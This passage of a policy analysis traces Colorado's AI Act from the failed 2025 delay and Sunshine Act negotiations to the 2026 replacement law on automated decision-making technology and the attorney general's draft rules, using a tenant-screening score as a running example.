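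Weiser's point about enforcement deserves weight because his office alone would have had to enforce the Act. His plan for the assessments is less convincing. BSA itself argued in 2024 that a developer generally cannot see how a customer uses its system, while the deployer can. A software company's assessment might find bias in a tenant score, but it would probably miss the effect of a cutoff that a landlord chose later.

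On May 5, the day he testified, Weiser joined Polis, Denver mayor Mike Johnston and others in a letter asking lawmakers to delay the Act until January 2027. The Senate postponed SB 25-318 indefinitely the same day, reportedly at Rodriguez's wish, according to Glasser, Chung and colleagues in *Colorado’s Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)*. The next day, House Democrats tried to add a delay to an unrelated bill and failed. The session ended on May 7 with the Act unchanged because lawmakers could not agree on a revision or a delay, KUNC (2025) reported. The bill's late introduction probably made agreement harder, since it left about a week to settle changes to nearly every major part of the Act.

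### The AI Sunshine Act and its rival

Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to have lawmakers revisit the Act. Rodriguez introduced a much shorter bill, the AI Sunshine Act. It would have repealed the 2024 Act but kept three rights for people subject to AI-assisted decisions: to know about the system, to get information about the decision, and to see and correct their data.

The version in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* would have required a deployer to tell people in advance which product it would use and at what stage. Within 30 days of using the system, the deployer would have had to list the types and sources of personal data involved, along with the twenty personal characteristics that most influenced the output. The bill removed the duty of care, the risk programs, the deployers' impact assessments and the right to appeal to a human. Developers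 would instead have had to analyse whether foreseeable uses of their systems might break consumer protection or civil rights law, and give the analysis to their customers. Weiser had suggested a similar division of work.

The bill was stronger than the Act in one respect, because it covered any score that a human reviewer "considers" when making a decision. The landlord could not have avoided its requirements by citing its clerk's review. The bill also left out the clause giving the attorney general exclusive power to enforce the law, which the coalition had wanted removed so that district attorneys could sue. It still barred private lawsuits over its own requirements.

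The rival bill, *House Bill 25B-1008*, sponsored in the House by Democrats William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, would also have replaced the Act. It would have confirmed that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI. From January 2027, it would also have required companies to tell consumers when they were communicating with an AI system in certain situations, such as when a chatbot grants or denies a loan. A landlord would not have had to tell an applicant about a tenant score that only the landlord's clerk saw, because the applicant would not have been communicating with the AI system.

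EPIC's Kara Williams testified for the Sunshine Act in the Senate, and her colleague Calli Schroeder testified against HB 25B-1008 in the House. EPIC objected that the House bill gave "no real protections" because it only restated existing law. That is nearly right, but the bill also said expressly that people could bring discrimination complaints against developers, and it required AI contractors to cover public bodies' costs if the contractors' products broke the rules.

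By supporting the Sunshine Act, EPIC retreated far from its 2024 demands, which included impact assessments, a ban and private lawsuits. EPIC said the bill kept only the most important individual rights and came out of negotiations with schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses. If the main problem is that people cannot challenge a score they do not know about, as in Mary Louis's case, the choice makes sense, because an impact assessment they never see does little for them directly.

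However, EPIC's description was generous in saying that people would learn "how and why" a company had reached a decision. The committee version required only a list of influential characteristics, not reasons. An applicant might have learned that her credit history mattered without learning that her score of 48 fell below a cutoff of 60.

### How the deal collapsed

The Sunshine Act passed its first Senate committee 4 to 3 on August 21, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025). By August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that he had agreed to drop the list of twenty characteristics and postpone the law by three months. The Colorado Sun described a tentative agreement among consumer advocates, "some in the tech industry" and others.

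The deal broke down over liability. The bill would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when the use of a system led to a violation of law, which generally means that a harmed person can recover full damages from either one. The clause covered violations of other laws as well as the bill itself, so it would have helped a tenant suing under housing law to hold the software company responsible along with the landlord.

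The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that an amendment introduced late on Sunday would have created joint liability and removed a safe harbor. But the bill had included joint liability from the start, so the loss of the safe harbor was probably the more important change. Under the committee version, a developer could avoid joint liability by showing that the customer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that the developer had forbidden it or could not have foreseen it.

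Joint liability is one answer to the objection that Chamber of Progress raised in 2024. If nobody can tell whether the developer or the deployer caused the discrimination, the injured person does not have to find out, and the two companies can divide the cost. Without a safe harbor, though, a careful developer could have had to pay when a landlord misused its system in a way it had expressly forbidden. Tech leaders warned that AI development would leave Colorado, since no other state had such a rule. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

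On Monday Rodriguez, facing likely defeat, rewrote his bill to only move the Act's start date to June 30, 2026. The sponsors of HB 25B-1008 had also reduced their bill to a delay. Titone withdrew her name from the Senate bill and urged colleagues to vote against it. The Senate passed the bill on August 25, the House passed it on August 26, and Polis signed it on August 28, according to Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

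### Whether the delay was justified

Supporters of delay had some good arguments. The Act did not define a "narrow procedural task", and it let the attorney general decide whether to write rules on the contents of notices and assessments. Companies had reason to hesitate before paying for a compliance program while the governor and attorney general were asking lawmakers to change the law. Carter told KUNC (2025) that lawmakers needed "breathing room", and Lindstedt argued that a special session was a poor place to rewrite the law, as Kiowa County Press reported.

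The argument that the Act would cost small firms too much was stronger for start-ups that built high-risk systems than for small deployers. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees were already exempt from the most expensive duties if they met the Act's conditions, but the start-ups had no similar exemption. Lawmakers could have added one, as SB 25-318 had proposed, without delaying the whole Act.

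Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO and three other groups, not including EPIC, argued against delay in *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law*, a briefing for legislators. They pointed out that companies would have had nearly two years to prepare, and accused technology and venture capital groups of moving "the goalposts" instead of negotiating. They argued that a delay would reward this. They wanted narrow changes, such as closing the procedural-task loophole and giving the attorney general more resources.

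The record supports part of that accusation. BSA accepted impact assessments and a duty of care in 2024, but by August 2025 the bill that KUNC described as industry-backed contained neither. But BSA had also offered detailed amendments, and some technology companies seem to have accepted the Sunday deal, so it is too simple to say that the whole industry refused to negotiate.

Rodriguez blamed big technology companies for wrecking the deal, and Titone told The Colorado Sun (2025) that they "do not want any liability". Senator Julie Gonzales, who voted for the delay, criticised the intense lobbying in a speech on the Senate floor. These accounts come from lawmakers on one side, but Meghan Pensyl of the industry group BSA also said publicly that the proposed deal "fell short", according to Alamosa Citizen. Together, the statements are good evidence that industry opposition helped to sink the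 deal, but they do not show how much companies spent or how many votes they changed.

More time could have helped with vague definitions and missing rules, but it was less likely to settle the dispute that ended the August talks, over who should pay when an AI system discriminates. The new date gave lawmakers another regular session before the Act took effect, and they used it to replace the Act.

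## Colorado's replacement law of 2026 and its rules

A working group set up by Governor Polis outlined the law that replaced the Colorado AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the group's proposal gave companies duties only where automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" a consequential decision. ADMT is technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Lawmakers adopted the terms "ADMT" and "materially influences" almost unchanged.

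In April 2026, before Colorado had a replacement bill, xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to stop the 2024 Act. xAI argued that parts of the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It objected mainly to the provisions on algorithmic discrimination, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The US Justice Department then moved to intervene. On April 27, a federal court issued a temporary restraining order that blocked enforcement, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

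EPIC expected the new law to make some or all of xAI's claims moot. That seems right for the duty of care, which the new law removes, though xAI could still object to the disclosures that remain. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October the case was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. Without the suspension, the 2024 duties could, on a literal reading, have applied from June 30, 2026, because the new law does not repeal the old one until January 1, 2027.

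Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, the legislature passed it on May 12 and Polis signed it on May 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad bipartisan support. The cosponsors included Titone, as well as Lindstedt and Carter, who had sponsored the rival bill in 2025.

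Advocates and industry were no longer on opposite sides. At the Senate hearing on May 5, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association supported the bill, while Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The ACLU of Colorado and Consumer Reports had signed the same letter as EPIC in 2024.

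### The two laws compared

The right-hand column follows the signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | High-risk AI systems in eight areas of life | ADMT in seven of them, without legal services |
| Test of influence | Output assists the decision and is capable of altering the outcome | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
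| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk management | Written program | None |
| Impact assessments | At first use, yearly, and after substantial modifications | None |
| Notice before the decision | Use of the system, its purpose and the type of decision | Use of the system and how to learn more; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the system's role; product, developer and data sources on request |
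| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | By a trained person who can override the decision, if commercially reasonable |
| Reports | Discrimination, to the attorney general within 90 days | None from companies |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Cure period | A defense for companies that found and cured their own violations | 60 days if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, except for knowing or repeated violations; expires in 2030 |
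| Start date | February 1, 2026, then June 30, 2026; never enforced | January 1, 2027 |

The maximum penalty is still $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Weiser had warned in 2025 that policing the old Act would be a huge task. The new law is easier to police, but $46,190 is still very little money for the law's only enforcer.

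EPIC got some of the changes it wanted in the law's definitions. The definition of ADMT covers simple scoring formulas as well as sophisticated models, as EPIC had asked in its 2024 Scorecard. The exception for "narrow procedural tasks", which EPIC had called a loophole, now applies only to tasks that don't generate a prediction about a person or materially influence a decision. The law also drops the exemption for small businesses, but this has limited effect because the old exemption mainly spared small deployers from risk programs and impact assessments, which the new law doesn't require of anyone.

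The law also settles the dispute over liability that ended the August 2025 talks. Under state anti-discrimination law, a court can hold both the developer and the deployer liable for a decision that ADMT materially influenced, dividing liability according to their relative fault. It can hold the developer liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. That limit gives developers the protection against customers' misuse that they had lost in the Sunday deal. A developer or deployer generally cannot use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts onto the other. The law makes clear that a company selling scores can be liable to injured people, but it creates no new joint liability.

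### What "materially influence" means

To qualify, an output must both be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Mondaq called this a higher bar than the old test, which required only that an output be capable of altering the decision. If "affects the outcome" means that the applicant would have got the apartment without the score, the bar is much higher, and few people could prove it. But the list of examples ends with altering *how* someone makes the decision. If that is enough, a score that the clerk relies on counts even if she might have rejected the applicant anyway.

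CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's, where the technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The comparison is fair, because Colorado lacks California's automatic exemption for systems with human review. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a system falls outside California's rules if a person who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

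In July EPIC told the attorney general that it supported Colorado's definition. This is a little surprising, since Fitzgerald and Williams had objected in 2025 to Connecticut's phrase "alters the outcome". EPIC's position makes sense on the broader reading, but asking for a rule that adopted that reading would have been safer.

The draft rules that the attorney general's department filed in August did not define "materially influence". The department proposed two standards for when an output is more than de minimis and asked the public which to adopt, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Both included a rebuttable presumption of material influence. The department chose the second standard in its October draft, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Under that draft,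 the department would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

### EPIC's verdict and the case for the new law

On May 14, EPIC wrote that SB 26-189 "removes many important safety and testing requirements", namely the duty of care, risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. It called the remaining rights limited and objected that many likely users of ADMT were exempt. Hospitals and other health care organisations covered by federal privacy law are indeed largely exempt outside employment decisions, as are insurers covered by the state's separate insurance rules. Lenders and schools are mostly not exempt, but may use their existing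 federal notices and procedures.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) took the opposite view, that the revision moves attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes. There is a good practical argument for attaching duties to individual decisions. It is easier to check whether a rejected applicant received a disclosure within 30 days than whether a company took reasonable care, which lawyers can argue about for years. It is also easier for a small landlord to write a letter than to run a risk program.

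But individual disclosures are a poor way to find discrimination. An applicant can learn that a score counted against her without learning that it leads landlords to reject disabled applicants twice as often as others. Finding that disparity requires comparing results across many applicants, and normally only the landlord or the software company has the data. The 2024 Act required the landlord to consider the risk of discrimination, but the 2026 law does not require it to check, so saying that the law regulates "outcomes" is an overstatement.

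### What EPIC asked the attorney general to restore

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and allows him to write others. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, sent suggestions on July 13 in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026). They wanted the rules to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" in the law.

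They first asked for a broad reading of "consequential decision" that would include any use of ADMT that could meaningfully affect a person's safety or well-being, including emotional and reputational well-being. Their examples included selecting workers for layoffs, placing pupils in gifted programs, and assigning tenants to particular units. Several of the examples fit the statute's seven areas, but the general category does not, because the legislature wrote a closed list that the attorney general can only clarify. The department's August proposal simply referred to the statutory definition.

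The groups also asked for a rule that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a decision from the law. The October presumption largely has this effect. A company whose employee approves every recommendation would have to produce evidence that the employee exercised independent judgment, and the company is the party most likely to have that evidence.

Their comments on chatbots concerned an exception for tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. They feared that an employer could ask ChatGPT to score applicants and then claim the exception because ChatGPT doesn't normally produce scores. The statute already supports their position, since the exception does not apply if the system produces a score that materially influences the decision. The harder problem is that a developer must provide documentation only if it marketed, sold or otherwise supplied the system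 for such decisions. An employer that chose to score applicants with a general chatbot would therefore have to explain the scores without that documentation.

The groups wanted the affected person's perception, not the deployer's, to decide whether an outcome was adverse. They were right that a company can avoid sending a disclosure by deciding that nothing bad happened. But their solution is hard to apply, because a company cannot know within 30 days how every customer feels about a decision. The statute's more objective test covers denials, as well as terms that are materially worse than those for similar people and likely to limit access. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August proposal, left the first judgment to the deployer. However, its examples included a partial scholarship and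 a higher security deposit, so a company could not safely treat every approval as a good outcome.

The groups wanted the pre-decision notice to describe the system and its purpose, the weight it gave to different personal characteristics, its training data and its testing procedures. They also wanted plain language, suitable translations and a format that works on phones. The August proposal adopted most of these format requirements but not the list of contents. A public posting could hardly show each person how a system had weighed their data, so some of this information fits better in the post-decision disclosure.

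### Recovering impact assessments through privacy law

The legislature had just removed the requirement for impact assessments, so EPIC and its allies needed another legal basis for them. They turned to the Colorado Privacy Act, the state's general data protection law, which already requires some companies to assess risky uses of personal data in advance and lets the attorney general demand those assessments. The groups asked the attorney general to clarify that companies must assess the risks before deploying ADMT, and cited California's rules, which require this when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision.

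Their proposed notice would have supported this request by showing people whether the system had undergone the Privacy Act's assessment for profiling and, if so, how the company had weighed the risks against the benefits. In one way this went further than the 2024 Act, which gave people no general right to see assessments.

The request for a general duty was ambitious, because the attorney general's power is to implement and clarify the law, and a rule restoring a duty the legislature had deliberately removed would be easy to challenge in court. A rule making companies disclose an assessment that another statute already requires would be easier to defend. But the Privacy Act generally doesn't protect job applicants and employees, so its assessments could not replace the old ones for hiring. Weiser was also unlikely to support this request, because he had told lawmakers in 2025 that deployers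 should not have to carry out costly impact assessments. The August proposal included neither the duty nor the disclosure.

The groups' last main request concerned the right to cure. EPIC and its allies argued that a company usually cannot cure the loss of a job or an apartment, because someone else will have it within 60 days. That is a strong reason for the attorney general to offer cures rarely. The groups also called the cure period an "unlimited" free pass and asked him to end it by rule, but the statute already ends it in 2030, and a rule could not repeal it sooner.

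### From the August proposal to the October hearing

The Colorado Department of Law's proposed rules move much further toward EPIC's position on explanations. The statute requires a description of the decision and of the system's role in it. In August the department proposed that the disclosure also give the principal reasons for the decision. Citing "internal standards" would not be specific enough. If a score was one of the reasons, the company would have to reveal the score and the personal data behind it. A company that could not accurately explain the system's influence would violate the law. The proposal would restore much of the explanation that the 2024 Act required and add disclosure of the score.

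The proposal would also require human reviewers to be independent of the original decision-maker whenever feasible, to have suitable training and to work without the help of ADMT. A company that claimed a review was not commercially reasonable would have to prove it. Companies would have 45 days to finish a review and give reasons, and would have to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime where possible.

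The department planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but the draft is dated October 6, less than three months before the law takes effect. Kara Williams testified for EPIC at the hearing on October 26. That day, EPIC also filed further comments jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, asking for stronger rules. Technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short time to comply and conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

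Crenshaw of the US Chamber asked for at least twelve months after the final rules before their obligations applied, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. The department had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", a commitment he said was not binding. His complaint about timing is reasonable where the rules add detail that companies must build into their systems, but the basic duties have been in the statute since May.

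Crenshaw also argued that the presumption of material influence confuses correlation with causation. If a careful reviewer independently agrees with an accurate tool, the decision will match the tool's output and trigger the presumption. This is true, but the reviewer's notes could rebut the presumption. Without a presumption, the state would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking.

Another dispute concerned data sources, which the October draft requires a company to identify by name. The draft also presumes that the company knows any source its vendor used. Crenshaw would allow categories such as "public records". A person trying to correct a false debt needs to know which company reported it, so EPIC has the better case on names. Crenshaw has a stronger case on the vendor's sources, because the statute requires this information only to the extent that the deployer receives it from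 the developer. He also opposed giving people their final scores, which he thought could help someone reverse-engineer a model. One applicant's score would reveal little, though a large set of scores might reveal more.

By early December 2026, there was no sign of final rules. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes the January start date as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the statute contains no such condition.

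### The tenant score under the 2026 law

In the running example, a landlord's clerk rejects an applicant who scored 48 against a cutoff of 60. The score is ADMT, and renting a home is one of the seven areas. Under the October draft, the presumption of material influence would apply because the clerk looked at the score and the decision matched it.

The landlord could try to rebut the presumption, and the draft recognises consistently applied "hard cut-offs" as grounds for doing so. This most sensibly refers to a separate criterion, such as a minimum income that the applicant didn't meet, because a cutoff applied to the score itself shows that the score decided the case. The final rules should make this explicit, because a landlord could otherwise argue that strictly applying a cutoff of 60 takes the score outside the law.

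Before the decision, the landlord would only need to post a notice on its application page. Within 30 days of the rejection, the applicant would get a disclosure, which under the August text would state her score of 48, the personal data behind it, and that a score below 60 meant automatic denial. The landlord might be able to avoid this, because the August text lets a company that must send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act use that notice instead, if it adds information about the system and the person's rights. Many tenant-screening reports fall under the federal act, which does not require the landlord to give its principal reasons. EPIC had warned in July against guidance that sets lower standards for some sectors, and this provision could do that for landlords.

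If the file contained someone else's debt, she could have it corrected, and under the August text the landlord would have to repeat the decision with the right data. She could not demand that the score itself be corrected. If the debts were her own but the system had ignored a housing voucher, as Mary Louis alleged in her case, she could ask for human review and send proof of the voucher. One August example supports her. In it, a company refuses to renew a lease, and the reviewer must consider evidence that the system lacked. Another example, about a store credit card, helps the landlord, because it lets a reviewer confirm a denial after checking that the system worked and the score was too low.

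She might still not get the apartment, because the landlord would have to hold it during the review only "where possible". If the landlord had sent no disclosure, the attorney general might give it 60 days to send one, and by then another tenant would probably have moved in.

Nobody would have had to check whether the score discriminated. If she suspected that it did, she could sue under existing anti-discrimination law, with more information than Louis had at the start. The software company would share liability according to its fault if the landlord had used the score as intended. If the landlord had used it in a way the company had not intended or contracted for, she could recover under that provision only from the landlord.
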